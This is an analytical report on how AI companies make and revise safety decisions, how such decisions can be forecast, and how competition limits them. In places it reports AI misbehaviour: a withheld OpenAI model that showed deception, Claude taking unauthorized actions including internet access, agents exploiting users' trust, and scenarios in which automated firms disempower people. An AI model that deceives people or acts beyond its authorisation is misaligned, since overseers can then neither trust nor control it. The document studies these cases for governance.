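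But the written procedures don't fully account for either decision. Under the 30-minute rule, staff are supposed to pause the activity that set off the alarm, whereas in September OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for three areas, and deception isn't one of them, so the "bar" that Jain said the model had missed was probably an internal standard or a judgement. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules, so people at OpenAI seem to have been writing the routine while they made the decisions.

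There are many hints of bargaining. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Siddiqui describes a staff meeting earlier in the month at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Employees had been resigning, and former researchers were issuing public warnings. OpenAI's president was expected at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement.

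These facts make it easy to infer, but do not establish, that safety researchers gained influence because the company couldn't risk losing more of them, and that executives wanted something to show the president. OpenAI has not published who argued for releasing the model, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the leadership followed its advice. The *Wall Street Journal* had the news before the announcement, which suggests that someone told the paper, but doesn't show on whose behalf.

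The routine reading is the best supported for the pause, but the public evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra isn't enough to choose among the three readings. The most useful missing document would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, if it made one. A recommendation to hold the model back because it had failed a standard set months earlier would support the routine reading, while a divided recommendation followed by a week of meetings would support the bargaining reading.

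### How product teams rank risks

One company's decisions in one month are weak evidence of how AI companies choose in general. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a more systematic approach, using interviews with 35 people at IBM who build products based on AI agents. Each interviewee ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. They then drew a diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

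Lee and colleagues counted how many of the interviewees raised each consideration:

| Effect | Consideration | Interviewees, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a risk's priority | The agent would do its task badly | 14 |
| | Users would lose trust or find the product hard to use | 13 |
| | Failures in live use would be severe | 12 |
| | The company would break regulations | 11 |
| | Clients were worried, or the risk affected current business goals | 9 |
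| Discouraged work on a risk | Engineering cost | 22 |
| | The risk belonged to another team or fell outside the person's role | 15 |
| | Safeguards would make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| | Other business priorities | 10 |
| | Time pressure | 9 |

Interviewees generally put risks to the product ahead of risks to society, such as lost jobs. One put off dealing with the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". Regulation affected this ranking somewhat, because possible legal or financial penalties made harm to other people a risk to the business too.

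Some interviewees gave a risk higher priority because nobody knew how to prevent it, which a simple preference for easy work does not explain. One ranked leaks of confidential data highly for this reason, while risks with a straightforward fix tended to get lower priority.

Many of the safeguards also made the products less useful. Teams required agents to ask a person before acting, limited the tools agents could use, or replaced open-ended planning with a fixed sequence of steps. One interviewee said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. Jain described a similar trade-off at OpenAI, between keeping a model persistent and reducing its unauthorised behaviour.

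These counts show only what people brought up in hour-long conversations, so the 13 who didn't mention engineering cost may still have found it a problem. All the interviewees had worked on reducing such risks, which may make them more careful than their colleagues. Three IBM employees coded the transcripts, though researchers from outside the company helped develop the themes. Most importantly, the interviewees were building products for uses such as customer support, so the study is only indirect evidence about a decision to release a frontier model.

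It does show how a risk can go unaddressed without anyone deciding to accept it. One interviewee's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. Fixing the flaw was not a priority for that team, so the interviewee's team had to look for a workaround. An analyst using the rational actor reading would ask why IBM chose to tolerate the flaw, and might never find anyone who had made that choice.

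### When developers rewrite their own rules

Safety frameworks are supposed to keep incentives from swaying a developer's decisions, but the developer writes the framework and can change it. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. ARI's paper doesn't name the companies or the commitments. The group was about to publish its own proposal for a federal law, and a bad record for voluntary promises would strengthen the case for such a law.

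A developer can revise its safety policy without breaking a promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists plans for periodic updates among the features that such policies share, along with commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. An analyst can tell whether a revision weakens a commitment by comparing what the old and new versions would require for the same model.

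By that test, OpenAI's actions in August 2026 don't look like a retreat. It said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and told Axios that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But the changes it had already made had tightened its rules. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would take roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These were internal requirements, though, so the company could relax them as easily as it had introduced them.

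Anthropic is a better example for ARI. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own commitments from its advice to the industry, which seems to leave the company with fewer obligations that hold regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic disputes this. In August it told Axios that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed, and that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

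The third company is presumably Google, but ARI's paper gives no evidence about it that a reader can check. The documents therefore support only the narrower claim that developers revise their own rules and that at least one revision has weakened a promise. ARI's claim about the lack of outside control is better supported. The government interventions of June 2026 concerned the release of particular models and did nothing to stop a company from changing its policy. Law has begun to play a part, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under Californian and European rules, but OpenAI also writes that document and expects to update it.

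A developer whose model crosses a threshold can apply the safeguards, hold the model back, or change the threshold. The third option is easy to forget, and an analyst who treats the published rule as fixed will expect more compliance than there is likely to be. Changing a rule does have a downside, because journalists and staff will notice, and that downside is probably greatest just after an incident.

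### Where the method goes wrong

The most obvious problem with analysing decisions in this way is that developers make them in private. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't sit in on the meeting that approved it, so they rely largely on the company's own account. A company has reason to say "the model fell short of our safety standards" rather than "we were short of computing power", even if both are true.

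OpenAI has since become slightly more open. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes arrangements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to work inside the company, including discussions with employees and rules for settling disputes and publishing results. The assessors' job is to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may learn what the company knew and when, which would fill a large gap, but their assignment doesn't obviously cover who argued for what before a release.

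Knowing how things turned out can also distort the analysis. In the invented example, a developer that releases without a test will gain 10 in nine cases out of ten and look wise, although its decision was bad. A developer that withholds a model never finds out whether it was right. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users, so critics and admirers can disagree about whether holding it back was needless or prevented serious harm.

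The best protection is a record made before the outcome, showing what the decision-makers knew, which options they considered and how likely they thought each result was. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September could serve this purpose if outsiders could read it. Without such a record, people may remember being surer of a decision than they were.

Analysts can also explain too much by personality. If OpenAI's decision came from its routines, the engineers who set the alarm thresholds may have mattered more than Altman or Jain. But news reports quote Altman and Jain and leave out the engineers, so readers can easily attribute the company's choices to Altman's ambition or Jain's high standards.

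Comparing companies is a partial check on this. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also paused some of its AI work after cyber incidents, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. In one incident, a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation had allowed internet access. Anthropic has different leaders and had said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, yet it responded to a similar failure in much the same way. The two companies were under the same public pressure, so they are not independent cases, but their similar responses are a reason to examine their shared situation before Altman's character.

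## How well the decisions of companies and governments can be predicted

The main objection to actor-centred analysis is that a developer's decisions are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Testers can measure what a model can do, but a developer's intentions are hidden and can change suddenly. Military planners have argued about the same problem since the Cold War.

### Capability times intent

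In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer described how governments perceive threats:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula multiplies estimates of capability and intent, so the estimated threat is zero if either is zero. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy many American cities, but American governments don't prepare for this because they put Britain's intent to attack at practically zero. Ranking countries by capability alone would place Britain above North Korea as a threat.

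The formula is imprecise because intent has no unit of measurement, whereas arsenals are easier to model mathematically. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, notes that models of military capability had a long history, while models of nations' goodwill or malice towards each other were more recent.

In its 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, the US Department of Defense announced that it was moving from a "threat-based" model of planning to a "capabilities-based" one, which focused more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary would be. The department reasoned that it couldn't know which countries or groups would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate the methods they might use. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, added that intelligence about enemies' capabilities, as well as their intentions,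 would never be perfect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War*.

This makes sense for equipment that takes years to build and stays in service for decades, because a country's enemies can change in that time. Iran was buying American fighter jets in the 1970s but became an enemy of the United States after the 1979 revolution. A missile defence would still be useful after such a change, because its usefulness doesn't depend on who fires the missiles.

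*Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an essay published by USNI News, called capability-based planning "intellectually lazy" because it spared planners the work of studying a real adversary. The criticism has some merit. Planners can't afford to prepare for everything an enemy might do, so even if they refuse to guess who the enemy is, they still have to guess which capabilities matter. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had knives and some flight training, and an inventory of their weapons would not have revealed that they planned to crash hijacked airliners into buildings. But studying an adversary can also produce wrong answers, even about its capabilities. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and found none.

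### Green's experiments

Both sides of that argument assume that intent is hard to estimate. Experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, give some idea of how hard. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a case from New Zealand, where the government split its electricity generator into three competing companies in 1999. Contact Energy, a private rival, had its executives play the managers of the various generators in simulated trading. Their behaviour in the simulation differed so much from what they expected of the real market that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

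A company that ignored a misleading role-play would have had no reason to report it, so Green needed a fairer test. He used real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, often with the names changed. They included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam. Participants read a description and a short list of possible decisions. Some chose the decision they thought most likely. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, and the group's decision counted as its forecast.

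For the nurses' strike, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The two sides arranged their own meetings and had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Of 22 groups, 18 reached the same settlement as the real parties.

The table gives average accuracy across eight conflicts. The figures come from Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*; Green and Armstrong (2004), *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*; and Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured analogies for forecasting*.

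| Method | Who made the forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking from the list at random | Nobody | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students (354 forecasts) | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts on the subject, on conflict or on forecasting (106 forecasts) | 32% |
| Game theorists' judgement | 23 game theorists (101 forecasts) | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Experts who compared each conflict with similar ones | 46% |
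| Role-play | Groups of students (105 forecasts) | 62% |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The most common outcome among the role-play groups was right for seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. Role-play was much less reliable in some conflicts than in others. Only 29 per cent of groups got a protest by Dutch artists right, compared with 90 per cent for the dam.

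Experience didn't improve the experts' predictions. Those with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts were right 36 per cent of the time, and those with more were right 29 per cent. Green and Armstrong suggest that experts seldom get the clear, prompt feedback they would need to learn from experience. A conflict can last for years, adversaries leak false information, and a decision-maker who hears a prediction may act to avoid it.

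Structured analogies are a cheaper method than role-play. In the version described in *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004), an expert lists as many similar past conflicts as possible, rates how similar each one is to the current conflict, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes being forecast. Someone else then turns the ratings into a forecast. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time. They may have done better partly because they already knew more about that kind of conflict.

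Acting out the other side's position seems to predict its decisions better than imagining oneself in that position. In *Role Thinking*, Green tested forecasts made by imagining the position in nine conflicts, and they were little better than guesses. This is discouraging for adversarial risk analysis, which relies on the same kind of imagination, although Green's forecasters didn't have that method's explicit probabilities.

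### Problems with the samples

Green wrote to 558 game theorists for the first study, and only 21 sent back forecasts. Of those who refused, ten said that game theory didn't suit the problems or that they had too little information. Green found no evidence that those who took part had built formal models, so the experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the design was biased in favour of the game theorists. For example, they could skip conflicts they found hard, and nine of the 21 skipped some. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had run many of the earlier role-plays.

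Other researchers suggested that game theory might suit some other kinds of conflict better. Green rejected the criticisms in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), and later added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists got 39 per cent right on the new conflicts, compared with 26 per cent before, but the role-players got 63 per cent.

The more serious weakness is the small sample of eight conflicts, which Green chose partly because information about them was available. He and Armstrong wrote most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended. Someone predicting a future decision has to write the list without knowing which option will be chosen, and may leave that option out. In 2005 Green knew of no comparable research apart from his own and Armstrong's.

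The eight conflicts exclude the case that is probably most relevant to AI developers. In this sixth conflict from the first study, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that was harming patients. Green later dropped it because only one side took part in the role-play. Game theorists' predictions were right 37 per cent of the time on average with Panalba and 28 per cent without it, which implies that they were right about Panalba roughly four times in five. The role-players did about as well, while students using unaided judgement were right only about a third of the time. This is only one case, but experts may find it easier to predict what a board will do alone than how a bargain between two sides will end.

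### Games about an AI race

Green could compare each role-play with what really happened, but nobody can do this for games about the future of AI. The best known of these games is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Teams play large technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. They spend resources, negotiate and make some moves in secret, while a facilitator runs the game.

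Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experiences of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. They report that no team delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns. They acknowledge that players' and facilitators' biases may affect what happens. Axios was less careful in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

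If the 43 games were a random sample of possible futures, an event that happened in none of them would probably have less than a 7 per cent chance of happening in reality. But all 43 used the same design, so if the designers set the value of a lead over rivals too high, every game will have the same error. The players also know that nobody will sue them, resign in protest or die, so they may decide differently than they would in reality.

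In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the kind of choice that no team made in the games. Its decision shows that it would be risky to treat how often something happens in a game as its probability. It doesn't refute the games' results, because OpenAI was already selling an earlier Astra and had less to lose than a team giving up a decisive lead.

The charity behind Intelligence Rising seems to understand this. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), it presented another game, Science 2030, alongside experts from Google DeepMind and a British research agency, as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science. Engineers use a wind tunnel to test whether a wing will hold in a given wind, and they estimate how likely that wind is by other means. Similarly, players can discover that an agreement they trusted fails once one side cheats, which is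 useful to know even if nobody can say how likely cheating is.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Forecasting tournaments produce probabilities, and AI systems have become very good at these tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has its team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the questions it gives to AI bots. It compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

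| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on another benchmark, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

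The bots' results don't show that AI can now predict what AI companies will do. Some of the questions were about companies, such as one in the spring on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. But all the spring questions were to be settled within a few months, by May, and by public evidence. The leading bots rely heavily on searching the news, which doesn't help them predict a decision that a company has told nobody about. OpenAI's September training pause, for example, became public only several days after it began.

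Metaculus also found that in the spring the bots beat the professionals on questions with a numerical answer but did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are the usual forms for questions about decisions. There were only 63 yes-or-no questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so the difference may be due to chance. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for most questions, but it tends to make a forecaster miss the rare month when a company does something new.

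Decisions that nobody is betting on pose a further difficulty, because forecasters have no market price to start from. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were given for some questions.

It is hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones when the decisions they predict are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance each month that a certain developer will pause training, and another gives 15 per cent. Over the next year, the developer pauses in exactly one month. If the months are independent, the chance of that result is 34 per cent under the first forecast and 30 per cent under the second. A year of evidence therefore barely distinguishes the forecasters, although one considers a pause three times as likely as the other does. Forecasting tournaments reduce this problem by asking hundreds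 of questions, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so there are few such decisions to ask about. A good record on other questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is weaker evidence than a record on decisions of this kind.

### Capability forecasts have missed too

Capabilities can be measured only in models that exist. People planning next year's safeguards have to forecast what next year's models will do, and such forecasts have often been badly wrong. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, and the actual score was 50 per cent.

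AI forecasting is another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which was much closer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, but by August 2026 he considered the models close.

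Extrapolating a trend works only if the analyst picks the right trend. An analyst looking at the four Metaculus scores up to mid-2025 would have concluded that the bots were falling further behind. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an extrapolation that put AI ahead of the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Both were reasonable readings of data about the same ability.

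Capability forecasts have some advantages. Once a model exists, people can test it and quickly find out whether a forecast was wrong. Steinhardt's forecasters and Silver also both predicted slower progress than occurred, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise note that experts have underestimated AI progress. An analyst can partly correct for a consistent error like this, but forecasts of what a board will decide have no equally simple correction.

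But the Pentagon's reasoning in 2001 applies poorly to AI, because it depended on planners being able to anticipate capabilities decades ahead, even though they couldn't say who would have them. The Metaculus bots went from far behind the professionals to roughly level in about a year. By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in force in August 2026. Companies can change their minds quickly, but their written rules, staff and routines often change more slowly than the models do. A company's published rules are therefore useful evidence about its next decision, even though it is free to rewrite them.

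### Which decisions, and how far ahead

Decisions that many people make separately, such as whether to buy an AI product or try a common fraud, are the easiest to forecast. Past rates are a reasonable guide for perhaps a year, as long as nothing changes everyone's incentives at once. For public decisions with a deadline, such as a vote in a legislature or a stock market filing, results from forecasting tournaments support forecasts a few months ahead, and an AI system now forecasts about as well as a team of professionals.

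When a few known parties are about to settle a dispute, such as a government and a developer negotiating over a release, role-play is probably the best forecasting method available. Structured analogies are an alternative that takes fewer resources. Green's results support using role-play to forecast the next decision in the dispute, but not a chain of ten decisions. Even if each forecast had a 62 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being right would be less than 1 per cent.

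Secret decisions by a single company are much harder to predict, particularly their timing. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August 2026, so an outsider could reasonably have expected another pause within a year, but would have had no basis for predicting the date of 20 September. Conditional forecasts are more promising. Outsiders cannot predict when OpenAI's monitoring will next raise a serious alarm, but if it does, the company will probably pause the activity under its 30-minute rule unless the alarm proves false.

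Analysts have little basis for forecasting particular decisions several years ahead. By then, a company may have different leaders, a different party may be in government, and models may have abilities that nobody has planned for. The best an analyst can do is consider a range of actors and capabilities, and look for precautions that would be worthwhile across most of them.

A rough forecast is sometimes enough, as it was for the air marshals in Rios and Rios Insua's example. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to require companies to give notice before a release needs to know how likely it is that some company will release a dangerous model without warning. It doesn't have to predict which company or in which month.

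## How far competition limits what any actor can choose

The regulator in that example can ignore which company releases the dangerous model, because several companies might do the same thing. Many people who build AI apply this reasoning more widely. If one developer holds back, they argue, a competitor will soon build the same model, so the cautious developer loses its lead and the world gains nothing. Replaceability is the degree to which, if one actor held back, another would do the same thing in its place. If developers are highly replaceable, there is little point in analysing their individual decisions, and an analyst would do better to study the technology and the competition.

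The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology is profitable or militarily useful.
2. Several actors can build it.
3. Rivals overtake any actor that holds back.
4. It therefore makes little difference who decides, or what they decide.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the rival also does the same thing at about the same time and with about as much care. Suppose that if one developer withholds a dangerous model, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous one six months later and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. Withholding it prevents the harm in one case out of ten and gives potential victims six months to prepare in the other nine.

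Replaceability also depends on what the other actors will do. If five developers could release the model, and each would do so whatever the others did, each can truthfully say that holding back alone would not prevent the release, although all five could prevent it by holding back together.

### Competition as a filter

The argument is related to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, since people have to invent and adopt technologies. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism, which avoids this objection. People choose their technologies, but groups whose choices make them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer, outsell or be copied by the others. Over time, the technologies in use come to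 be mostly those that help groups compete, whatever people originally wanted.

The premise that rivals overtake whoever holds back may be true over a century but not over a decade. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, and the country fell behind Europe in weapons and machinery. In the 1850s American warships forced Japan to open its ports, and within a few decades a new government had bought or copied foreign rifles, railways and factories. The earlier rulers had been able to hold out for so long because no rival could punish them for it.

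Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. For AI risk, the relevant period is often a few months. Competition may ensure that somebody eventually builds a very capable model without determining who builds it first or what safeguards it has.

### Structural risk

A structural risk arises from the situation actors are in, such as competition, rather than from any one actor's malice or mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that analysts who divide AI harms into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. In early 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive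 brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. They assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same. That assumption is very close to the conclusion of the replaceability argument, and their own example, the fatal Uber crash, doesn't fit it well. The pressure on Uber's staff made some dangerous shortcut likely, but a particular decision caused this death. If the engineers had left the emergency braking system on, the car could have stopped.

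The military examples fit better. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a government might worry that an enemy could destroy its nuclear weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, it would be under pressure to attack first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. A calmer leader might wait longer, but would have the same reason to worry.

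Structural explanations still involve decisions, because one actor's situation consists largely of what other actors have decided. Uber's engineers, for example, had to work around the threat that the chief executive would choose to close the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves recommend changing many actors' behaviour at once through regulation, legal liability or treaties, which somebody would have to decide on.

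### Harm that nobody chooses

Two accounts of AI catastrophe rely on competition much more heavily. In the "production web", a story that Critch and Russell use to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, companies start selling software that recommends profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that keep human workers can't match their automated competitors' prices, and almost all of them automate or close. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then begin trading mainly with one another, because dealing with slower human-run companies holds them back, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else.

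For years this makes most people better off, since goods are cheap and many of those who lose their jobs get generous payments. But the companies pursue goals such as profit and market share, which they learned by imitating human executives, and they no longer need customers or workers to achieve them. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are too well protected and too necessary to shut down, and farmland and drinking water are running out.

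Nobody in the story wants this outcome, though many people decide on steps towards it. A board that votes to automate is choosing between automation and bankruptcy. The story is fiction, however, and it assumes that companies which hold back "quickly fall behind", which is the premise that most needs testing. It shows how a catastrophe could happen without a culprit, but gives no reason to think competition is that strong in every industry at once.

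Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument in more detail. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, people lose both their wages and their power to strike. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits also has less reason to do what its citizens want.

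Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people, and competition to prevent people from stopping it. A company that keeps humans in charge of its investments and suppliers will make slower and worse decisions than one that puts AI in charge. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. People might stay rich while losing influence, or they might become unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more productively.

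The argument depends heavily on whether laws can protect those who resist. A factory owner who refuses to employ children is at a disadvantage only if competitors may employ them, and many countries have solved that problem by banning child labour for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that such laws exist because states need their people, and that AI would weaken this need. That may be true late in the process, but it is much less convincing at the beginning, when governments still depend on workers' taxes and votes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a related assumption, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. During that time, people would still be making decisions that could interrupt AI progress.

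### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the competition between developers into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

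*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. With enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with safety of 0.8, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises that chance by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.008. However, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The cut is worthwhile, and the rival reasons in the same way.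 They stop at 0.5, where another small cut would gain and lose the same amount. For *n* teams, safety settles at

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

The result is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each team's expected value is 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. This matches the race described in the replaceability argument, in which everyone would prefer a safer outcome but nobody can reach it alone.

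Armstrong and colleagues calculate only these stable points, but their rules can also be used to work out what one team's restraint would achieve. If one of the two teams adopts complete safety and the other stays at 0.5, the less safe team wins 87.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. But if the second team knows in advance that the first will keep its promise, it has less need to cut corners, and its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12 per cent. The cautious team wins only a third of the time, but its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because removing the risk from its wins more than makes up for winning less often. With these figures, one team's restraint greatly reduces the risk only if its rival believes in it and responds.

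The table shows the chance of disaster in several versions of the race, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

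Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *µ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

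More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leading team that knows its closest rival is just behind will drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for having developers publish more test results, since competitors can use them to see how they compare. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. The example of the cautious team also depends on its rival being able to see what it does.

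The model has one race and one winner, whereas several AI companies sell competing systems at the same time. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but in practice some customers will pay more for a system that follows instructions. The number of teams and the enmity between them are also fixed at the start, but people can change both. Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing so by merging projects, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

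### When leaders die

None of this is direct evidence about whether it matters who is in charge, which historians have long debated. Tolstoy thought that famous leaders merely gave their names to events they didn't control, while Thomas Carlyle thought that a few great individuals made history. Comparing leaders' records is a poor test of either view, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. A country that grows faster under a new president may simply be recovering.

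Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000 from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack or a plane crash is unlikely to depend on last year's growth rate. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The variance of these changes was 31 per cent higher than the countries' usual ups and downs would produce if leaders made no difference. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

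"Do Leaders Matter?" estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make an economy about 16 per cent larger after a decade. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader died in office, so the finding is that leaders differ, not that long-serving ones do harm. China is one of the clearest cases, with growth averaging 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

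Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where the estimate rises to 2.1 percentage points, but detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were some. The obvious explanation is that parliaments, parties and courts limit what a leader can do. But the method detects leaders' influence only if successive leaders differ, so it would also find no effect if democracies tended to replace leaders with similar ones.

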